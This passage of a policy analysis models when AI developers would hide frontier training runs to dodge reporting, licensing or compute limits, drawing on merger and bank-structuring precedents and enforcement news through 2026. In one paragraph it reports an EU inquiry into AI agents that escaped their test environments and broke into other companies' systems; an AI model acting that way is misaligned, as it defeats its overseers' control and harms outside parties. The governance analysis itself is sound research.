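Hiding a run would be a mistake even if the fine were small, as American fines are. SB 53's maximum was at one stage 10 million dollars, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a run costing 100 million dollars, those fines would be up to 10 and 30 million, far less than the 1.1 billion that hiding would add to the developer's costs. SB 53 allows no fine for a developer with revenue below 500 million dollars, but hiding would be a mistake for that developer too. It would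 also be a mistake in Illinois, whatever fine the state's law allows.

Small fines can also make it cheaper to ignore a duty than to carry it out. If a duty costs 5 million dollars to carry out and the fine for ignoring it is 1 million, a developer that has hidden nothing saves 4 million by ignoring the duty, even if the Attorney General catches it every time. Tying fines to compute cost would have discouraged such open neglect. A larger fine therefore improves reporting, while the stealth penalty and the loss of open sales already deter hidden runs.

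The extra cost of hiding a run, compared with complying, also shrinks as the threshold falls. At 10^24 the stealth penalty is about 1.3, so hiding adds about 30 per cent to the cost of a run, and avoiding compliance costs of 17 per cent would offset more than half of that. The executive order's threshold for biological models was ten times lower still, at 10^23. For runs of that size, most of the deterrent would have to come from the loss of open sales and the risk of discovery.

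### What a report sets in motion

A developer may worry less about filing a report than about what follows, most predictably testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, says that providers of very capable models must have outside experts test the models and must monitor them after release. Only the testing costs that the law adds belong in r, the cost of reporting in the decision rule. SB 53's preamble notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them much of the work was under way before the law required it. SB 1047 would have added to the cost by requiring a yearly audit by an independent assessor, which SB 53 does not require.

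Hiding a training run would be worthwhile only if the whole set of duties cost at least 1.7 times as much as the run at the EU threshold and at least 11 times as much at the US threshold.

A frontier model can earn a great deal in a month, so delay could cost a large company more than any test. Reporting might delay a model's sale, but hiding the model would not save that revenue because the company cannot sell it while keeping it secret. Delay is a reason to hide a model only if the developer wants it for its own use, and SB 53 lets such a developer proceed while sending the state confidential summaries.

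Reports also create legal exposure. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own published plan or makes a materially false statement about the risks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and at 1 million dollars each, 770 violations would match the extra cost of hiding a run of 10^26 operations. The law probably has a larger effect on what developers write, since a company that is liable for departing from its plan has reason to promise little in it. Ziosi lists how detailed these plans should be among the choices California still has to make.

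Fear for trade secrets is harder to dismiss as a reason to avoid reporting. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, and its rule would have treated all submissions as confidential. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish and exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. If a report still had a 1 per cent chance of leaking to a competitor, hiding a run of 10^26 operations to avoid that risk would be justified only if the leak would cost the developer more than 77 billion dollars. At 10^25 operations the figure is about 2.3 billion dollars, which might seem possible for the most valuable secrets. But companies with secrets worth that much tend to train far above 10^25, where hiding a run costs much more.

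Developers may also fear, with some reason, that a government will later use its register of large runs to enforce a ban. When BIS invited comments on its reporting rule, Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked it to add a registry of chips. Chaudhry was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. An authority would need the same kind of registry to find runs that a later law prohibited.

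The decision rule gives a rough value for staying off such a register. For the 450-million-dollar model, the ability to hide under a ban is worth only 7 million dollars, and hiding from a reporting regime to preserve that ability would cost 291 million. If the model is instead worth 10 billion dollars whether or not it is secret, and the other values stay the same, hiding from a reporting regime costs 2.2 billion more than reporting, but being able to hide a similar model under a later ban would be worth about 7.6 billion. If reporting today made hiding impossible later, a developer that put the chance of a ban above 29 per cent would do better to hide from the start.

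That calculation assumes secrecy does not reduce the model's value. If secrecy halved it, hiding today would cost 6.2 billion dollars and the option to hide later would be worth only 3.6 billion, so hiding today would not be worthwhile even if a ban were certain. Fear of a future ban is therefore a serious motive mainly for organisations that would keep a model secret anyway, such as a government laboratory or a company that uses its best models only for its own research. A firm that earns its money by selling access has little reason to hide a model because of that fear.

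### Enforcement up to December 2026

California authorities have few ways to find a hidden run. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protections. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most of the engineers who build and run a cluster. California's general whistleblower law still protects those engineers if they report a violation.

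The EU has gone further, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

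Those 30 companies are the best evidence so far of how developers fail to comply with a disclosure rule. They sold their models openly but left out a required document. Their duty concerned copyright, not compute, but the incentive is the same because skipping a filing costs a company less than building a secret cluster to avoid the requirement.

The best-known European inquiry concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other companies' systems. In October 2026, Euronews described it as the first test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had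 affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

An open letter to EU leaders that month argued more broadly that the EU should build the capacity to check providers' claims, including claims about compute use, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At present the Commission can impose large fines but has weak means of detecting violations. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million, but only after the AI Office had learned that something was wrong.

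None of these enforcement steps concerns a hidden training run, and no fine under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that no hidden run exists, because neither California nor the EU routinely checks for one.

### Why avoidance is the likelier response

A developer who wants to escape a reporting duty has much easier options than hiding a training run, and the simplest is to stay just below the threshold. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations produces practically the same model as one of 1.01 × 10^26, but only the larger run crosses SB 53's threshold. Since the developer gives up almost nothing by staying below it, even a modest compliance burden can make this worthwhile.

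Staying below the compute threshold appeals only to developers near it. By 2025 the largest open runs had passed 4 × 10^26 operations, and a company at that scale would have to give up three quarters of its compute to avoid California's law, SB 53, so it would rather report. Developers could also divide work between several projects or companies to keep each below the threshold, an old tactic in merger and banking law. SB 53 addresses one version of this by adding affiliates' revenue together. But a well-funded laboratory with no product could spend billions on training and still escape most of the duties because its revenue is below 500 million dollars.

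Other disputes arise over how to count operations. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. The proposed BIS rule counted this as two operations, so a developer that counted it as one would halve its reported compute. Laws also differ on which stages of development count toward the total. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original run. SB 1047 would have treated a modified version of a covered model as a new covered model if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars.

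Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a harder case. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate it, but SB 53 does not mention it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to write synthetic text. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if the synthetic text counts, which is above California's threshold, and 9.5 × 10^25 if it does not, which is below it. A company could defend the lower total in good faith.

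Outsiders can hardly settle such questions, because they disagree about which developers are above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that analysts put a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above existing runs. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was already within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and SB 53 requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

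Harned describes how a company could exploit the EU's focus on models sold in Europe. In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. A company could keep a teacher above the 10^25 threshold off the European market and sell only a student below it. Harned doubts that this would work, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other tests. Staying below the threshold is a more reliable way to avoid the rules in California, whose definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone. As an example of what this definition misses, the Carnegie Endowment cites DeepSeek's latest models, which fell below the threshold even though US government testing found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. There is no evidence that DeepSeek chose their size to avoid the law.

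Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion under the EU Act. Such conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense for the company. They sort it into three tiers. A company may try to put its product outside the Act's scope, for instance by adding a human reviewer so that the system seems less autonomous. It may claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Or it may accept that the Act applies and argue for a category with lighter duties. A company could get lighter duties by keeping a model below 10^25 or by persuading the Commission that a larger one poses no systemic risk, although a company that makes an honest case to the Commission is using the procedure as the Act intends.

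The Act's high fines help explain why a company would choose avoision over evasion. Yew and colleagues cite the maximum of 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, but that applies to prohibited practices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Model providers face a lower maximum of 3 per cent, which is still enough to make it worthwhile to stay within the letter of the law.

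The argument so far rests largely on precedent. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the AI Act, which was still new, and took many of their examples from elsewhere. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar traits that fell outside the legal definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

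## Evasion of reporting thresholds in mergers and banking

People in other fields dodge reports that cost very little to file, although by the arithmetic so far, a developer who only has to report a training run would be foolish to hide it. American companies have priced takeovers just below the amount at which they must notify the government, and bank customers have split cash deposits so that their banks would not report them to the Treasury.

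### What happened when fewer mergers needed a report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of a merger above a certain size and then wait before completing it. The wait lets the agencies decide whether to challenge the deal while the companies are still separate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Before 1976, rivals often merged quietly and hoped that they would be too hard to separate by the time officials noticed. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

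Late discovery would also help a secret AI developer. The decision rule assumes that a developer who is caught loses the model. If the developer had already gotten the model's full value and only had to pay the fine, hiding the 450-million-dollar model would earn 147 million dollars instead of 57 million. Evading a ban would then be much more tempting, since obeying it earns 50 million. Reporting would still earn more than hiding, at 348 million.

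In 2001 the minimum size of deal that companies had to report rose from 15 million dollars to 50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure what the reports had been doing. His sample covers more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared deals that no longer needed a report with larger deals that still did, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. If ΔR is the change in the yearly number of mergers between competitors and ΔO the change for all others, the effect of the exemption is

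(ΔR − ΔO) for newly exempt deals − (ΔR − ΔO) for deals that still needed a report.

Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affected mergers between competitors of every size, such as a fashion for consolidation. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose by about 324 a year. The result hardly changes if very large deals or software companies are left out. In his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), Wollmann puts the yearly revenue of the companies bought in these extra mergers at 53 billion dollars over ten years, or 60.6 billion by another method. (The factors he lists for the lower figure multiply to about 50 billion.)

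These companies were not evading the duty to report, because Congress had lifted it. The increase shows that the duty had been discouraging mergers, even though a reporting requirement does not itself prohibit them.

Alec Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold led to more mergers but not that they did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and such codes usually cover far more than one market. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel affected. Stapp also noted that the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine a year after it, too few to show whether enforcement weakened. Some of the 324 extra mergers may therefore have been harmless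 deals that became cheaper.

Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, largely avoids the problem with industry codes, because patients use clinics near their homes and local markets are easy to define. About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of those purchases had to be reported. When a reported purchase would have left a local market with very few owners, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90 per cent of cases. It almost never stepped in when an exempt purchase had the same effect, even if the buyer gained a monopoly. For buyers seeking that level of concentration, avoiding a report was worth almost the whole value of the deal. Wollmann finds that patient survival fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 per cent, after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration.

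### Deals priced just below the line

A buyer whose deal is just above the notification threshold could try to lower the price. The Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to escape notification, so a company that does this is evading the rule rather than legally avoiding it.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for such cases among 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They counted the deals in 2.5-million-dollar bands on either side of each year's threshold and used the average of the neighbouring bands as the expected number. They found 176 deals in the band just below the threshold, where they expected 121, and 96 in the band just above it, where they expected 141.

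Several checks support their reading. Hotel and property deals, which never need a report, showed no cluster. The cluster also disappeared when the researchers tested each year's deals against the following year's threshold. Deals just below the threshold more often included earn-outs, later payments that depend on how the acquired company performs. Earn-outs leave the buyer some discretion over the value it assigns to the deal. Buyers in deals just below the threshold also paid a smaller premium over the fair value of a private company's net assets, and more often kept the seller's chief executive on. The cluster came mainly from mergers within one industry, the kind most likely to worry the agencies.

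Kepler and colleagues also found that industry profit margins rose by 1.1 percentage points more after mergers between competitors just below the threshold than after similar mergers just above it. Their direct evidence on shop prices is much more limited, since it comes from three acquisitions, only one of them just below the threshold.

Round numbers could explain part of the cluster. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only five to ten in each nearby $100,000 interval. The threshold was exactly $50 million until 2005, when it began to rise with national income, so before then a preference for round prices could look like evasion. But buyers of hotels and property presumably like round numbers too, and their deals showed no cluster. Wollmann also found no clustering in dialysis, which he attributed to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification.

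Even if Kepler and colleagues are right about all 55 excess deals, that is only about three a year over 19 years, compared with Wollmann's 324 extra mergers a year among companies that had no duty to report. Kepler and colleagues say the 55 would have added nearly 6 per cent to the agencies' in-depth reviews, but that is true only if every one would have drawn such a review. They think their method misses other evasion, since it detects only deals near one threshold. Still, most companies that escaped notification did so lawfully.

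Private-equity funds have had an especially easy lawful way to avoid reporting acquisitions. In Chicago Booth's *Is the FTC Targeting 'Stealth Consolidation' by Private Equity?*, Wollmann gives the example of a fund that buys a company for 120 million dollars when the threshold is 110 million. If one of the fund's investment vehicles pays 75 per cent and another pays the rest, the law usually counts the two stakes separately. The larger is worth 90 million, so the purchase need not be reported.

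Filing costs too little to explain why these buyers avoid it. The FTC estimated that the form in use until early 2025 took an average of 37 hours to complete, according to The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). At 200 dollars an hour, that is 7,400 dollars. With a filing fee of up to 125,000 dollars, the total is roughly a quarter of one per cent of a 50-million-dollar deal. Delay also costs something, but an order to sell what they have just bought costs far more.

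Companies also seem to avoid disclosures meant for investors rather than antitrust agencies. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a study of disclosure to investors, which depends on whether a purchase exceeds 10 per cent of the buyer's assets. The share of mergers between competitors falls sharply at that threshold, which suggests that buyers worry about who besides investors will read the disclosure.

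### Splitting cash deposits

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the Treasury, together with the customer's identity. The bank fills in the form and the money goes through as usual, so the requirement places almost no burden on the customer. Banks file roughly 20 million of these reports a year.

Tax and criminal investigators can search the reports, so a customer with undeclared income or drug money has good reason to avoid being reported. Such customers began splitting large sums into several deposits below 10,000 dollars, a practice known as structuring. Each deposit was lawful in itself, and the duty to report fell on the bank, so courts disagreed about whether the customer had committed an offence. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions in order to prevent a report, even if the money was obtained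 legally. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

Splitting a payment to stay below a reporting threshold takes little effort. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno 160,000 dollars and wanted to pay 100,000 of it in cash without the payment being reported. The casino lent him a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than 10,000 dollars each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting transactions to avoid reporting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge the same year.

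People with lawful income also split deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 structuring investigations by the tax authority and found that the money came from lawful sources in about nine out of ten. Drug traffickers are probably under-represented in that sample because they more often face other charges. Even so, many shopkeepers and restaurant owners had split deposits when a report would have done them little or no harm.

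People evade reports that could lead to serious consequences, such as a blocked merger or a criminal inquiry, but they may also evade a report they only mildly dislike if doing so has almost no downside. A reporting rule for AI is safe from evasion only if hiding a run would be worse for the developer than everything it fears from the report.

### Compute structuring

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) use "compute structuring" to mean splitting or altering computing work to escape regulation, and compare it to splitting financial transactions. SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications toward the original run's total, so dividing the work does not take a model below the threshold. Unlike bank customers before 1986, a developer who divides a run and reports nothing therefore breaks the existing rule, and no legislature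 needs to create a separate offence.

Seferis and Fist think authorities could probably detect compute structuring, because fewer than ten cloud companies can support the training of a frontier model and those companies already record who rents their machines. But their proposal also needs the companies to report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, which they so far do only in part. Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They say efforts to identify customers and monitor computing work are moving too slowly, although they are also unsure how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring. Cloud records would also reveal little about a developer that owned its chips.

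Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. They count a safeguard as effective if it stretches that to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then. They don't claim that detection would make evasion impossible. A bank customer, by contrast, loses almost nothing by spreading deposits over a month.

Evading AI compute rules differs from evading reporting thresholds in banking and mergers mainly in how much the evader loses. Ten deposits of 9,000 dollars still add up to 90,000 dollars, and a company works just as well whether it was bought for 49 million dollars or 51 million. But splitting a training run to hide it makes training less efficient and leaves the developer with a model it can't openly sell.

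The decision rule can show how much this matters when a report can lead the authority to block the run. Suppose the developer reports before spending anything, and the authority then forbids the run with probability b, leaving the developer with its permitted alternative. With the 450-million-dollar model, reporting pays an expected 348 − 300b million dollars. The table gives the value of b above which hiding the run pays more.

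| Stealth penalty (s) | Chance of detection (p) | Payoff from hiding | Hiding pays more if the chance of a block exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | $57 million | 97% |
| 1.3 | 20% | $227 million | 40% |
| 1 (no penalty) | 20% | $257 million | 30% |
| 1 (no penalty) | 1% | $345 million | 1% |

The last row is closest to the position of a bank customer or a company with a deal slightly over the reporting threshold. When evasion is free and detection unlikely, a 1 per cent chance of being blocked is enough to make hiding worthwhile. At a stealth penalty of 3, hiding is worthwhile only if the authority would block nearly everyone who reported.

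With a penalty of 1.3, about what Rahman's figures imply for a run of 10^24 operations, the developer's situation is much closer to the merger case, provided that secrecy does not reduce the model's value. If secrecy halved that value, hiding would be worth 47 million dollars, less than the permitted alternative, so the developer would report even if a block were certain. The merger and banking records are therefore most relevant to small runs by organisations that want a model for their own use, under a rule where reporting often leads to a refusal.

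## Licensing of training runs on the model of drug approval

A developer that needs a license for a training run has to wait for a decision and may be refused, whereas one that only has to report the run can start at once. Under licensing, the chance of approval and the length of the wait therefore determine whether applying is better than hiding the run.

Since 1938, companies have had to submit evidence of safety to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Congress introduced the requirement after more than 100 people died in 1937 from taking a liquid medicine that its maker had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The FDA at first had only 60 days to refuse permission, but a 1962 law gave it 180 days and required companies to run clinical trials. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing the largest AI models, starts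 from this history. It calls the method approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests.

### The stages of approval

*Certified Safe* bases much of its argument on drug regulation, but it takes its procedure mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs. It proposes a new agency to oversee every model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations.

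| Phase | What happens | What the developer needs in order to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses the project with the agency and states how much compute it plans to use | A compute report; runs above 10^26 operations enter the full process |
| Before training | A board of officials and independent experts checks the developer's application | A training authorisation |
| Training | The agency monitors the run while both sides draw up safety requirements and a plan of tests | Agreed requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
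| Testing | The developer carries out the tests; the agency repeats a sample of them | A deployment card stating where and how the developer may use the model |
| After release | The developer reports incidents and repeats tests; the agency inspects | Continued compliance, or the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The training authorisation matters most for hidden runs, because the developer must get it before using any compute. In the application, the developer describes the model and its data, gives a timetable, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during the run. The developer must also show that its safety measures and data centre security match those predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than predicted, the board can pause the run.

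Clinical trials can take up to a decade, partly because each phase needs its own approval. Training a large model takes several months, and the plan saves time by using those months to agree on the tests. Even so, *Certified Safe* counts delay among the "deep" problems, which need much more work before such a scheme could succeed.

### Laws and bills up to December 2026

No government appears to have adopted a licensing rule like this for training runs. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, but the US government later turned against regulation, as CSIS recounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual path to licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval, as rocket launches do now.

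Most American bills since then regulate release, or let the government stop a developer that has already begun. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require approval from the Department of Energy before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would license only the outside organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a similar power. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, and only if it posed an imminent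 threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or over a billion dollars in damage (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to a licence for training. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could redefine that term as the technology changed. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees a ten-year ban from the industry. In November 2026 it was still a bill, and its support among moderate Democrats was uncertain. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a regulator that would license developers above certain compute thresholds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects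 an American licensing law to be challenged under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

The American government has delayed model releases without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, as *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress sees this as formalising government approval for releases. None of these measures requires developers to get permission before training a model.

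### The value of future approvals

*Certified Safe* argues that only extraordinary circumstances would lead a firm to evade. Two of its reasons resemble those for complying with the reporting laws: few data centres can support a very large run, and an unapproved model is hard to sell. A third comes from drug regulation. Patents expire, so a drug company's profits depend on a stream of new drugs, and the same agency must approve each one. A company that cheats risks slower and stricter reviews for years afterwards. AI models lose their lead even faster, within about a year, so a developer that lost the agency's trust would soon have nothing competitive to sell.

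The decision rule can include this if S stands for the profit on future models that a developer would lose if caught. Hiding a run then pays

(1 − p)H − sK − p(F + S).

In the worked example, the developer of the 450-million-dollar model would obey a refusal if S exceeded 35 million dollars, the same threshold as for lost goodwill. Suppose it expects to apply for three more such models, each losing a fifth of its value during the wait and costing 10 million to apply for. If approval were certain, the three together would earn 600 million more than the permitted alternative, far above the 35 million needed. Even an 11 per cent chance of approval for each would be enough.

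But S shrinks as refusals become more common. If the agency approved 5 per cent of applications, each future application would be worth only about half a million dollars more than the permitted alternative, and S would be 1.5 million dollars. The prospect of future approvals therefore deters hiding least when the agency refuses nearly everyone, which is when developers are most tempted to hide. It is also a weaker deterrent when hiding is cheap. At a stealth penalty of 1.3, S would have to exceed 885 million dollars to deter hiding, which is more than three certain approvals are worth.

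Companies with approvals at stake have cheated. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, and in 2021 agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing took the risk because an aircraft maker seldom needs approval for a new design. That explanation does not fit Volkswagen, which needed emissions approval for new cars all the time, yet equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned of this when an employee defied his supervisors and told them.

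Volkswagen applied for approval and cheated on the tests, which cost far less than building cars in secret would have. A developer that badly needs the agency's approval has the same reason to fake its results, so licensing may prevent hidden runs but still lead to fraud. *Certified Safe* does not settle how serious this fraud would be, since the agency could repeat some tests itself.

### Refusals and delays

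Rivals keep releasing better models, so a model loses value while its developer waits. If the value halves every h months, a wait of t months leaves a share

d = (1/2)^(t/h).

The table shows what the developer of the 450-million-dollar model can expect from applying, in millions of dollars, if the value halves every six months and an application costs 10 million. These numbers are invented. The table assumes that a refused applicant obeys.

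| Chance of approval | 1-month wait | 6-month wait | 11-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 278 | 111 | 40 |
| 50% | 165 | 78 | 40 |
| 5% | 53 | 44 | 40 |

The developer would earn 348 million by reporting the same run, 57 million by hiding it and 50 million by obeying a ban. If the agency quickly grants licences to 95 per cent of applicants, the developer can expect to earn most of what it would under a reporting rule, and nearly five times what it would by hiding. With a 5 per cent chance of approval, it would earn about as much by applying as by obeying a ban, and slightly more by hiding.

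The FDA's median review time for new drugs was eleven months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. After an eleven-month wait for a licence, the model would be worth $126 million against a training cost of $100 million. Even with a licence, the developer would do better to drop the run and take the permitted alternative, so the chance of approval no longer matters.

Delay alone can therefore lead a developer to hide a run instead of applying for approval. In another example with invented numbers, approval is certain. After a one-month wait the developer earns 450 × 0.89 − 100 − 10 = 291 million dollars, so it applies. After an 11-month wait it would earn only 16 million, so it would rather hide the run for 57 million. Hiding becomes the better choice once the wait exceeds about eight and a half months. If the model's value halved only every two years, applying would still earn 209 million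 after an 11-month wait with a 95 per cent chance of approval. Drug companies can tolerate long reviews because their products keep their value for years.

Fast ageing also hurts the evader. In the example, the hidden run finishes as early as an open one. If it finished six days later, evading would earn less than obeying the ban. A slow licence is more likely to prompt evasion for small runs, because their stealth penalty is lower. At a penalty of 1.3, a developer certain of approval would rather hide than wait more than about two and a half months. Its hidden run could finish more than five months late and still earn more than obeying a ban.

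The plan's threshold of 10^26 operations gives a developer refused a license an option worth more than the 50 million dollars assumed here. As in California, it could train openly below the threshold and get a better model than by hiding a run of 10^26 operations. The agency could call in some models slightly below the threshold, but the developer could train further below it.

Outright refusal would probably be rare under *Certified Safe*. The board could ask for more tests, and the developer could alter the model or limit where it is used, so most of the burden would be delay, the length of which would depend largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity. An agency short of experts must either approve models it has barely examined, which amounts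 to a reporting rule, or let applications pile up, which at the current pace of AI progress soon amounts to a ban. Applicants' fees could pay for more reviewers. Such fees already supply just over half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

The delays in 2026 were much shorter. Export restrictions stopped access to two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International. If a model lost value at the rate in the example, a 19-day delay would reduce its value by about 7 per cent, which is too little to make anyone hide a training run.

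### Developers with little to lose

A company about to run out of money expects no future approvals, so S is zero, and it may be unable to pay a fine either. It is also unlikely to have the money for a hidden run at the plan's threshold, since Rahman puts the hardware for 10^26 operations at 3.8 billion dollars. But it could afford a hidden run at a lower threshold, and pressure to lower thresholds will grow. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations will cost 1 million dollars by 2028, down from over 150 million in 2024. An agency that wanted to keep licensing such models would have to deal with many small firms, some of which would apply only once. Penalties on individuals would help, because a failing company's engineers still have careers, which the ten-year industry ban in the Ban Superintelligence Act would threaten.

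Unauthorised use inside the company is a harder problem because it needs no customers and sometimes no hidden training run. A developer could train a model with full authorisation, fail to get permission to use it, and use it secretly. It has already paid for the training and incurs no stealth penalty. If secret use were worth 225 million dollars, half the value of open use, and the agency had a 20 per cent chance of finding out, cheating would earn 0.8 × 225 − 0.2 × 15 = 177 million, against 50 million for obeying. Even with 600 million in future approvals at stake, cheating would still earn 57 million. *Certified Safe* therefore rates this a deep problem and unauthorised training a shallow one.

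The main remedy for illegal use of a model inside a company is to protect and reward whistleblowers. A useful model has many users, any of whom could report it. If 1,000 employees knew that the use was illegal and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of telling the agency, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent. At that level of risk, cheating would still earn the developer 73 million dollars on average if it stood to lose only the fine and the model. If it also stood to lose 600 million in future approvals, it would lose about 306 million on average. Whistleblowing and the need for future approvals therefore deter cheating much better together than either does alone, provided that the company also sells models and wants to keep selling them.

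A government that trains a model for its own use has no customers to lose, and the licensing agency may answer to the same ministers as the laboratory. The government could exempt the project or approve it in secret, so it would have little need to evade a domestic licence. The prospect of needing future approvals can restrain a state only if those approvals come from abroad. American licences for overseas computing services give some governments a reason to keep the trust of the United States. The proposed treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs in a band below that limit. Both measures would have less influence over a state that makes its own chips and stays outside the treaty.

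## Limits on the compute that companies spend on new capabilities

Licensing controls whether a particular training run may start. Several proposals from 2026 would instead limit how much of its computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, and leave it free to use the rest for customers or safety research. Advocates call this "pacing" the frontier. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when companies develop AI of a given capability. A company could evade such a limit without a secret data centre, by doing the forbidden research on machines that the authority already knows about and recording the work as something else.

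### The proposals

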